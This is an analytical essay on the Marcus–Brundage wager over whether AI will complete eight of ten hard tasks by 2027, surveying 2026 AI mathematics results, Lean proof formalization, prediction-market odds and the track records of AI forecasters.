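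There is a little evidence on what AI can build from a short description. Cotra forecast an 80% chance that by the end of 2026, AI would turn a one-paragraph prompt into a simple two-hour story game as good as the worst ones people buy. She thinks this has probably happened, although she suspects that the AI-made games now on sale took more human work than a single prompt. In August, AI still could not make a ten-hour text adventure as good as a much-admired one. Both forecasts concern how good a game is, and an enjoyable game can still have bugs.

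If "bug-free" is taken literally, Marcus will almost certainly win this task however good AI gets. *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code*, a forecasting question on Manifold, added "reasonably" to the original wording, which the question's creator called silly and untestable. With that change and a deadline at the end of 2029, traders gave AI an 80% chance. For the bet, judges could have AI build about ten programs for people who can't code, pay independent testers to try to break them, and compare the results with those for programs from good human teams. Brundage has a fair chance if "bug-free" is read this way.

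### Open mathematical problems

To pass the discovery task, AI must make "paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries" with little or no human involvement. The strongest candidates from 2026 are in mathematics, which has no Nobel Prize. "Caliber" more naturally refers to a discovery's importance than to its eligibility for a prize, though a strict judge might still exclude mathematics.

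In the February trial, First Proof, models solved more than half of the ten questions with varying amounts of human help, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). The trial went better than Litt had expected. From May onward, AI also settled problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades.

| 2026 | Claim | Source of the result | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
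| May | Counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture | Internal OpenAI model | Nine outside mathematicians |
| July | Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture | Claude Fable 5 and Levent Alpöge | Calculation and Lean |
| August | Results on ten open problems | Internal version of Astra | Lean proofs by the same model |
| September | Solution to the Navier–Stokes problem | OpenAI agents | Lean, but not for the argument in the paper |
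| October | 722 manuscripts | OpenAI | Lean for about 42% of the main results |
| October | Proof that Yang–Mills theory exists | OpenAI model | Private committee of five physicists |
| November | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge and Claude | Several independent Lean checkers |

The Jacobian counterexample was the easiest to check. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which send each point in space to another point. According to the conjecture, such a map can be reversed if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere. The new map has a determinant of −2 everywhere but sends three different points to the same place, so it cannot be reversed (Roytburg 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*). Ordinary algebra software can confirm both facts.

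The unit distance problem is to find how often the same distance can occur among a given number of points in the plane. Experts had to check the proof. The Indian Express' *When machines do math* reports that nine mathematicians verified the construction and wrote it up, including Tim Gowers, who has a Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics. A week later, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, human researchers adapted the technique to disprove another major conjecture. This is good evidence that the proof contained an idea of some general use.

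Later claims have been harder to assess. According to e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal*, OpenAI used about 10,000 cooperating agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem in less than four days. The problem concerns the equations for fluid flow. In October a team under Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the accompanying Lean proof does not match the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. If Hansen is right, the theorem holds, but the human-readable argument in the paper still needs checking.

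The October manuscripts contained at least one serious mistake, a sign error that undermined one paper and two others that depended on it. OpenAI withdrew all three the next day. The Indian Express reported that 300 of the remaining 719 main results had Lean proofs. The Yang–Mills claim is the weakest so far, because nobody outside the committee can read the 1,147-page proof, and the committee itself wants to be convinced that it is correct. By contrast, outside mathematicians ran the Riemann proof through several checkers within a day. The 17-million-line proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had undetected bugs, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

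### Who gets the credit

The bet allows little or no human involvement, so disputes about credit affect whether a proof counts. Alpöge's guidance probably disqualifies the Riemann proof. Alessandro Maria Masullo also has a rival claim. Months earlier, he had shown other mathematicians a draft proof that he wrote without AI. The draft is now 900 pages long, and they are still checking it.

The unit distance result is a better candidate. In June, 16 researchers published the Leiden Declaration, which among other things reserves authorship of mathematical work for people. According to Silicon Reckoner's *Mathematics is not rational really*, Thomas Hales, who proved a famous conjecture about packing spheres, and Gowers both disagree with that part and cite the unit distance counterexample as a result legitimately authored by an AI. So two leading mathematicians already accept the point that Brundage's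 side would need to establish.

The ten August results are more complicated. According to Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model found the solutions, people used the same model to turn them into manuscripts, and it then formalized them. Older public models also solved one of the ten, which suggests that part of the achievement was deciding to ask. But choosing a famous problem seems a small contribution, since anyone can look up a list. A bigger concern is an allegation that some AI proofs drew on people's private chats. The judges could not settle that from a finished proof and would need the full record of how the system reached it.

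### Is any of it paradigm-shifting?

Almost all of these results answer questions that people had already asked. After the August announcement, Noam Brown of OpenAI said that Astra "isn't building new branches of mathematics", according to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge (Alberto 2026). Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told Roytburg in July that machines were "abysmal" at coming up with questions of their own. He also said that AI could not yet write a delicate 150-page proof, because it filled gaps with plausible nonsense, but AI overcame that second limit before the end of the year.

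Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July and then joined OpenAI's safety team, doubts that the first will last either. In Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, he recalled that people had said AI would never do mathematics, and then that it would never do research. Yu Deng, who won the medal the same year, expects people to keep supplying the theories while AI handles a growing share of the technical detail. Tsimerman's view has the better record so far, but the bet closes in a year, and AI could improve as he expects without doing so in time for Brundage to win.

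Two of the 2026 results might change how researchers in a field think. Terence Tao, another Fields medalist, said in March that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would almost certainly require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If Alpöge's proof contains either, that advance will matter far more than the theorem, which nearly everyone already believed. Mathematicians expect to spend months determining whether it does.

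The other is OpenAI's October claim to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-held assumption in computer science that limits how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. The hypothesis has consequences for database management and computational biology, so if the disproof holds, computer scientists will have to reconsider how fast computers could do many practical tasks. That would be closer to a change of paradigm than another solved problem. OpenAI has published the model's output for experts to check.

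A judge who takes "scientific" to mean discoveries about the natural world will find less that qualifies. Yang–Mills theory underpins modern physics, but physicists already use it because its predictions match their data, so a proof that it exists would change little of what they do. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that whatever solved the Riemann hypothesis doesn't extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding. Alberto's explanation, like Brundage's argument, rests on how easy mathematical answers are to check.

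Biology and chemistry usually need experiments, which take time and are mostly done by people. The judges would have to decide whether a technician who follows an AI's instructions counts as human involvement. How they read the terms therefore affects Brundage's chances more on this task than on almost any other. If mathematics counts, he already has several plausible candidates.

### How Lean checks a proof

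The last task is to turn ordinary proofs into formal ones. Lean, the most widely used language for this in recent AI work, treats a mathematical statement as a description of what would count as evidence for it, and a proof as a program that produces such evidence. Take the fact that two even numbers add up to an even number. Evidence that a number is even consists of a second number that gives the first when added to itself. The program receives this evidence for a and b, in the form of numbers r and s with a = r + r and b = s + s. It must return the same kind of evidence for a + b. It returns r + s, together with a justification of the equation

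a + b = (r + s) + (r + s).

A small part of Lean called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the axioms of logic and from facts it has already accepted. The check is the same no matter who wrote the program. A language model can make any number of mistakes while it searches for a proof, because the kernel rejects every attempt that has a gap.

The kernel can also have bugs. In September 2026, *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, described a flaw that let Lean accept a bogus proof only a few lines long, which Lean's developers have fixed. Programmers have also written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*).

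A mistake in the statement is harder to catch. The kernel confirms that a program proves the Lean statement, but it doesn't check whether that statement means what the paper says. For example, if a translator accidentally writes assumptions that contradict one another, any conclusion follows from them, and Lean will accept the theorem. Topos Institute (2026) puts this problem first among the challenges for large-scale translation. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* includes a wager about such failures, on whether a flawed proof of an important result will get past experienced Lean users for at least 48 hours.

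### How AI translates a paper

Mathlib, the main public library of formal mathematics, often lacks the definitions and earlier theorems that a paper relies on, so a system has to build them as well as fill in the steps the author skipped.

*Paper2Lean* (2026) describes a typical method. The system extracts the definitions and theorems from a PDF of a paper and maps their dependencies. Some AI agents then translate each statement into Lean, others check that the translation preserves the meaning, and others build the proofs and fit the pieces together. Lean checks the proofs exactly, and the agents can revise any step it rejects. But AI or humans must still judge whether the Lean statements mean the same thing as the originals.

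People used to do much of the planning for AI-assisted formal proofs. In September 2025 an AI system named Gauss helped formalize a strong form of the prime number theorem, which describes how prime numbers thin out. According to a discussion on Lean Zulip (2025), people wrote the plan Gauss followed and revised it when the system got stuck. In March 2026 the company behind Gauss announced that Gauss had helped verify proofs of the densest ways to pack spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. Math Inc's *Completing the Formal Proof of Higher-Dimensional Sphere Packing* (2026) calls this the only formalization of a Fields Medal-winning result from this century.

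### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

In August, Claude formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published his 129-page proof in 1995. Buzzard had a five-year grant to formalize the theorem and had been leading a community effort since 2024. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that dozens of Claude agents completed the formalization in 11 days. They produced 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib. By comparison, the formal proof of Hales's sphere-packing theorem took about 20 years of human work and about 500,000 lines.

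Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. They succeeded once they shared a map of which theorems depended on which, which let them see what to prove next and reuse one another's results. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem and occasional comments, such as a reminder to finish a particular step soon. Before an agent started a proof, other agents usually checked whether the statement was true, which caught several false statements early. The finished proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and two independent checkers accepted it. One checker also confirmed that the proof's statement of the theorem matches Mathlib's.

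This is very strong evidence for Brundage on the part of the task that worried Litt, since Claude built a large amount of missing mathematics on its own. The agents did have help from a well-known simplified account of Wiles's proof, which they followed, and from earlier human projects, from which they adapted 106 files. The code is not yet tidy enough for Mathlib, but the bet requires only that a computer can check it. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard said the result revealed nothing new about mathematics but a great deal about what formalization can now do. The advance in formalization is what matters for this task. A few days later, the blog Computational Complexity (2026) remarked that the news had "hardly caused a stir".

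Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem was expensive, however. Claude produced about six billion tokens, which *AIProver* (2026) cites as a reason to develop cheaper systems. In a smaller Anthropic project, agents running on three ordinary consumer subscriptions took three days to formalize Ivan Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

### Twenty papers out of twenty

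The amended terms of the bet require 20 successes out of 20, so they test reliability. One enormous proof is weak evidence of reliability, because a team can choose a project that suits its system and keep trying until it works.

*Paper2Lean* used the right number of papers, but all 20 were about mathematical optimization, the study of finding the best solution under given constraints. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports machine-checked proofs of the main theorems of seven papers, five of them from a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Its system usually treated earlier results as axioms, meaning it assumed them without proof. Two of the conference papers needed no extra axioms. The others might not satisfy the bet, which seems to require the system to prove any earlier results that aren't already in the libraries.

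The same system found a gap in one of the published proofs. That is useful to mathematicians but a problem for the bet, because nobody can faithfully formalize a proof that doesn't work. If 2% of published papers had a gap that the system couldn't repair, even a perfect translator would have only a 67% chance of formalizing all 20. The judges should replace any paper that turns out to be wrong, or count finding the error as a success.

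*AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 341 tasks from 24 advanced sources. Mathematicians wrote the formal statements, and the agents had to supply the proofs and any missing background. Success depended less on the area of mathematics than on whether the agents could build that background. This suggests that requiring papers from different areas will hurt Brundage less than one might expect, and that the value of N, the limit on extra background pages, will matter a great deal. *AutoformBench* reported results for a budget of $200 per task, while the bettors' million dollars would allow $50,000 for each of the 20 papers.

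Manifold traders gave an 83% chance that AI will meet a looser standard in 2029. Their market, *In 2029, will any AI be able to take an arbitrary proof*, requires AI to formalize at least 75% of the proofs in that year's online mathematics papers. A system that only just met that standard would have about a 0.3% chance of formalizing 20 random papers in a row. The bet's papers should be much easier than random ones, though, because the mathematics they build on is already close to what the libraries contain. Of the four hardest tasks, Brundage is most likely to win this one. Someone could run the test now if he and Marcus agreed on N and the judges picked the papers.

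## What the odds, forecasts and tallies show about each side's expectations

Marcus's first forecast about the ten tasks was that no single system would solve more than four of them by the end of 2025, and he added that he wouldn't be shocked if none were reliably solved. *2025 in AI predictions*, an annual roundup that scores such forecasts, lists this one as correct. It describes AI as perhaps able to pass the reading comprehension task, but not any four of the ten. In September 2025, traders on a related question in Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* gave a 28% chance that an AI would solve more than four that year.

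### Who is counting

On September 2, 2026, Marcus wrote that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". His count is defensible if a task counts as solved only once someone has shown AI doing it reliably. Nobody has run the 20-paper proof test, for example, or had experienced lawyers compare AI's briefs with good human ones.

But the judges can credit AI with a task that it could do at modest cost, even if nobody has tried it. Marcus's count could stay near zero until the judges start testing, then jump by several at once. His post also came just before Astra's scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games, so a count made now would probably look better for Brundage.

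Marcus and one of his critics rate his predictions very differently. Liron Shapira hosts Doom Debates, a show about the dangers of AI. He spent about 26 minutes of a July livestream, *Anthropic's AI Went on a Hacking RAMPAGE* (2026), on Marcus's 2022 predictions and advertised the segment as a demolition. Those predictions are about 2029, so they can't have failed yet, though they can look much less likely to hold. In the biographical note under his April 2024 essay, *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*, Marcus claims that nearly all the predictions he has made about neural networks since 2001 have held true. Neither man is neutral. Marcus does deserve credit for making predictions specific enough for critics to check, unlike someone who only says that AI is overrated.

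Brundage's later statements fit the bet he made. In 2025 he expected "something pretty clearly superhuman in most respects by end of 2027", which he called a very rough estimate. He could be right and still lose the bet, because a system that outdoes people in most respects might not write a Pulitzer-caliber book, an Oscar-caliber screenplay or a Nobel-caliber paper. He also thought that AI capable of causing billions of dollars in damage or hundreds of deaths would probably arrive in 2025, a prediction that *2025 in AI predictions* marks as likely false.

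Cotra used GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable to help score her forecasts about games. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she reports their judgments but doubts some of the evidence behind them. Models can search for evidence much faster than people, but the judges in Marcus and Brundage's bet shouldn't let a model judge its own performance on the bet's tasks.

### How 17% and 96% can both be right

In January 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of beating Brundage. In a related question on the same page, forecasters gave a 96% chance that AI would reach more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements before 2030.

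The second question already had a 96% forecast in an October 2024 copy of Metaculus, more than two months before Marcus and Brundage published the ten tasks for their bet. It almost certainly refers to the five tests in Marcus's letter to Musk, where Musk would have won if AI passed three by the end of 2029. The other forecast is about AI completing eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027.

The page also gives forecasts for two of the five tests, with a 99% chance that AI will be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions about it before 2030, and a 90% chance that it will be able to formalize arbitrary proofs. If we assume a 95% chance for the film test, 80% for the code test (the Manifold figure for "reasonably" bug-free code) and 30% for the kitchen test, and the results are independent, AI has about a 97% chance of passing at least three. The kitchen forecast has little effect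 on this figure because AI can fail that test and one other and still pass three.

Now give the same forecaster the ten-task bet and suppose, very generously to Brundage, that AI is certain to pass the six easier tasks. Brundage then needs two of the four hardest. If the proof task has a 90% chance and the other three have a chance x each, he wins with probability

0.9 × [1 − (1 − x)³] + 0.1 × [3x²(1 − x) + x³].

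At x = 7%, this comes to about 18%, close to his odds on Metaculus. One person could therefore consistently hold both forecasts if they were confident about films, novels and proofs but doubtful about prizes.

The forecast dates from the week after the bet, before the 2026 results in mathematics. Raising the proof task from 90% to certain raises Brundage's chance only from 18% to 20%. But if the judges count mathematics as scientific discovery and the forecaster raises the discovery task to 50%, his chance rises to 57%. His chance therefore depends far more on how the judges read "Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries" than on whether AI can formalize 20 papers.

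The two years between the deadlines also matter. In June 2026 the median forecast on Metaculus for the first "weakly general" AI system was June 23, 2028, about six months after the bet closes. About 1,700 people had made forecasts, and the range shown with the median ran from November 2026 to March 2032. Someone who shared that median would be unlikely to offer ten-to-one odds that AI will do eight of these ten tasks by the end of 2027.

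### What the stakes commit each side to

The table lists accepted bets on AI's abilities for which both stakes are known, including one new bet. In 2025 Michael Druggan bet someone who posts as Ludwig $1,000 at even odds that by the end of 2030 Litt would say AI had produced interesting mathematical research.

| Bet | Skeptic risks | Opponent risks | Skeptic breaks even at | Opponent breaks even at |
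|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kapor and Kurzweil | $10,000 | $10,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Barnett and Besiroglu with Tomás B. | $500 | $500 | 50% | 50% |
| Barnett and Besiroglu with Helm-Burger | $500 | $1,500 | 25% | 75% |
| Vitor and Alexander | $100 | $100 | 50% | 50% |
| Marcus and Brundage | $2,000 | $20,000 | 9% | 91% |
| Litt and Besiroglu | $750 | $250 | 75% | 25% |
| Ludwig and Druggan | $1,000 | $1,000 | 50% | 50% |

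Litt is the only skeptic who gave odds. Helm-Burger and Brundage gave odds on the other side, and Brundage's are the steepest in the table. Everyone else needed only to think they had a better than even chance of winning, except Marcus, and Barnett and Besiroglu in their second bet, who needed much less confidence than that. The stakes therefore don't suggest that these skeptics were sure AI would fail, and if anything, the optimists claimed to be nearly sure.

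Bettors' stated chances sometimes closely matched the odds. Barnett thought he would probably lose to Helm-Burger, but that his chance was above the 25% he needed to break even. Ten months into his bet, Litt still gave AI about a 25% chance, which was his break-even point.

The 10:1 odds in Marcus's bet with Brundage are far from Marcus's stated beliefs. In June 2026, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* that AGI would not arrive this decade and that the field was not even close. The odds came from Brundage's claim to be almost certain, and Marcus accepted them. Accepting them doesn't show that Marcus thought his chance of winning was as low as they implied.

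The two men's warning not to read Marcus's beliefs from the odds is therefore fair, but it means that the bet mainly tests Brundage's forecast. If AI passes only seven tasks, Brundage loses and his near-certainty will look like a mistake, though a forecast of 50% might have been sensible. Marcus could have taken the bet while expecting to lose, so if AI passes eight tasks, readers would have to look at his essays to see how wrong he was.

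Odds also reflect what someone believed when they agreed to them, and may not reliably show what they believe later. In Remmelt and Marcus Abramovitch's *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt loses $5,000 if there is no crash by the end of 2026 and wins $25,000 if there is one, so he breaks even if the probability of a crash is 16.7%. He later lowered his estimate to a quarter, which still made the bet worth taking, and then to about one in eight, which gave him an expected loss of $1,250. In a comment on the post, he wrote that he was sticking to his commitment, although he still thought a crash fairly likely.

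### Do skeptics hold out when someone has to judge?

The bets don't fit very well with the idea that skeptics lose when a bet has a clear measurement and avoid losing when somebody has to use judgment. Barnett and Besiroglu conceded a bet whose criteria were mostly benchmark scores, but Vitor also conceded a bet about pictures that Alexander and Gwern had judged by eye. Litt was the only judge of his own bet and gave up more than three years early, before AI had met the terms. Levy won a bet that was decided by a chess match.

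Caplan is the main holdout, but his exams come with model answers and a cutoff for an A, so his refusal to concede seems to be due more to the terms of payment than to vague criteria. The remaining bets are still open largely because they have later deadlines or harder tasks. AI may still learn tasks with checkable answers sooner, as Brundage's argument about reinforcement learning implies, but that isn't evidence that skeptics rely on judges to avoid conceding.

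Another complaint is that skeptics change the criteria once AI gets close. Marcus did add the single-system condition to his offer to Musk after two years. But some changes have helped the optimists, such as the use of robots in Alexander's pictures and the easier proof task in the bet with Brundage. Vitor and Alexander disagreed about how much the robots mattered. The easier proof task is in the published terms of the bet.

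The clearest shift is in what people mean by AGI. In 2022 Marcus asked for a system about as resourceful and reliable as a person. In June 2026 he endorsed a definition from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who requires a system with all human cognitive abilities, "and I mean all". Hassabis's examples were inventing general relativity and creating a new genre of art, and he added physical skills such as sport. This stricter test makes AGI harder to reach, and almost no single person would pass it. Marcus can adopt it without changing his theory, because he has always said that deep learning lacks something important.

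Some AI executives, by contrast, think AGI is close or already here. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, described himself as "70 to 80% there" on whether AGI has arrived, and expects an AGI that is still uneven within a couple of years, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026). Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has said AGI is already here, meaning an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. Because definitions of AGI are diverging, a list of tasks that both sides agreed on in 2024 is more useful than either side's announcement that AGI has or hasn't arrived.

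### Whose dates were further off

Optimists have a poor record on dates too. *2025 in AI predictions* assesses 12 forecasts for 2025. Only Marcus's was fully correct, one was partly correct, and nine of the ten misses expected too much too soon. It notes a selection effect, since people who make striking forecasts about the next year tend to expect AI to be impressive. The list is also a convenience sample, so nine in ten is not an error rate for optimists in general.

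Some of the misses were small. One forecaster wrote that a model about as good as OpenAI's o3 could fit into 256 gigabytes of memory by the third quarter of 2025. The roundup marks this as false but close, because the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3.2 scored about as well but came out in the fourth quarter. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025, defining AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could. After that prediction failed, he forecast AGI for 2026. If he still meant the same thing by AGI, Claude's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem suggests that his second date was about right, although another company built Claude.

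Forecasts about jobs and physical machines have missed by much more. In *Promises are cheap*, Marcus cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who said a decade ago that medical schools should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. The number of radiologists has kept growing. Marcus also recalls that Musk promised in 2019 to have a million robotaxis on the road in 2020.

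*Elon Musk Haters Have Found a Hilariously Easy Way to Make Money* (Tangermann) describes how a trader named David Bensoussan bets against Musk's timelines on Polymarket, a real-money prediction market. He had made more than $36,000, partly by betting that Tesla would not release an unsupervised version of its driving software by the end of 2025. A journalist would naturally interview a trader who had already profited, so his winnings don't establish what the average bet against Musk earned.

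A survey from late 2024 and early 2025 gives a better comparison, because its 421 forecasters answered the same questions before anyone knew the results. They were unusually optimistic about AI's abilities. Epoch AI reported that half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
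| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing faults in real Python projects | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

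The group was not too optimistic overall. It was almost exactly right on mathematics, too high on SWE-bench and too low on the other two benchmarks. OpenAI later found faulty tests in many of the SWE-bench problems that models had failed, which may explain some of the overestimate. The group underestimated revenue by nearly half, even though enthusiasts are supposed to exaggerate revenue. Earlier forecasters were also too cautious. In August 2022, forecasters on the site Hypermind gave a range for future scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice test in Barnett's bet, and the true score was far outside it, according to *AI forecasting two years in*.

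People who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher forecasts on benchmarks than people who expected them later. The later group was slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be chance. Epoch AI adds that someone who thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to real work can predict rapid gains on them and still expect human-level machines to take decades. Marcus takes a similar position in his reply to the *Nature* essay. A bet on a benchmark score would not settle his disagreement with Brundage, since both could expect the same score.

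So neither side's dates were always worse than the other's. The skeptics in these bets mostly expected AI to take longer than it did to manage a particular task on a computer. The optimists who missed badly were usually predicting what AI would do to whole occupations, or that it would be better than people at everything.

### What a wager leaves out

The amounts bet are small next to what the companies are spending. In an October 2025 lecture at the Royal Society in London, Marcus said society was making "literally a trillion dollar bet" that AGI is close. Investors have far more to lose than Brundage, but they can make money without AGI if customers keep paying for what AI does now, as the revenue figures above suggest many are. Investors' spending is therefore evidence that they expect AI to be profitable, but only weak evidence about whether they expect it to match people.

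Refusals to bet are another gap in this evidence. Musk's silence looks less like a dislike of betting given his comment about a Polymarket bet that Tesla would launch a robotaxi service before July 2025. He called it a "money-making opportunity", and the market's estimate tripled to about 40%. Only a service open to the general public counted, and that came well after the deadline, so people who followed him lost. Musk runs Tesla, so he could affect both the price and the result. Marcus can't control how well AI writes a novel, which is one reason a bet against an outsider tells us more than a bet on one's own company.

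Ambiguous wording can then decide who wins, and sites resolve it differently. On Kalshi, a regulated American market, a staff member decides whether the event meets the criteria. On Polymarket, owners of a cryptocurrency called UMA stake it on their votes, and the losing side forfeits its stakes to the winners. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* explains that each voter therefore tries to vote the way the others will. That usually means voting for the truth, because it is the easiest answer to agree on. But there may be no true answer to whether a screenplay is "Oscar-caliber", and voters could end up only guessing how others will vote.

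Marcus and Brundage's panel avoids this, because its members have no money on the outcome and can read the screenplay. But its verdict depends heavily on a few people's taste. The person who set up the Manifold market on Marcus's 2029 predictions promised to resolve it by "general consensus", admitted that this was not well defined, and refused to bet in it.

### When a neural network uses a proof checker

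Even a clear result on the proof task would leave people able to argue about who was right. Marcus has long argued that deep learning should be one tool among several, and the systems that formalize mathematics combine a neural network with Lean, whose kernel follows exact symbolic rules that people wrote. If such a system passes the test, he could say it works because it is a hybrid.

There is something to this. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others. Without a checker, its chance of finishing with no mistakes is

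0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.004%.

If Lean rejects every wrong step and the model can try each step up to three times, the model's chance of failing at a given step is one in a million, and its chance of finishing rises to 99.9%. The reliability that Marcus says neural networks lack came from Lean, a symbolic program, and not from any improvement in the model.

Proof checkers are much older than LLMs, but for most of their history people had to write nearly everything the checkers verified. In 2026 neural networks became able to propose steps that were nearly always right and to organize thousands of them. Marcus thought in 2022 that the field would have to invent other techniques to handle rare cases, and joining a language model to an existing checker is a modest invention by that standard. Brundage had written that no major new method was needed and that AI would do best where a computer could score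 its attempts. His forecast was the better one on formal proofs, though AI's success there depended on a symbolic checker to supply the scores.

The proof task also makes the argument harder to settle because it requires output "suitable for symbolic verification". A checker will test the output of any system that passes, whatever the system used along the way. To measure how much the checker contributes, researchers could give the same model the same 20 papers twice, once with Lean available throughout and once with a single submission at the end. A large gap would support Marcus's view that the network needs symbolic help, at least for long chains of reasoning. The bet allows either method, so the result would not affect it.

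Similar questions will come up outside mathematics. One of the 2029 predictions listed on Manifold is that "pure LLMs" will still hallucinate, though alternative architectures may do better. In March 2026 traders gave it 67%. If a legal research system stops inventing cases because it looks up each one before citing it, that wouldn't disprove the prediction, because the system is no longer a pure LLM. The prediction may be a reasonable claim about neural networks, but the distinction wouldn't matter to a lawyer using the system. Anyone betting on the theory needs to state which components the system may use, and Marcus and Brundage deliberately left that open.
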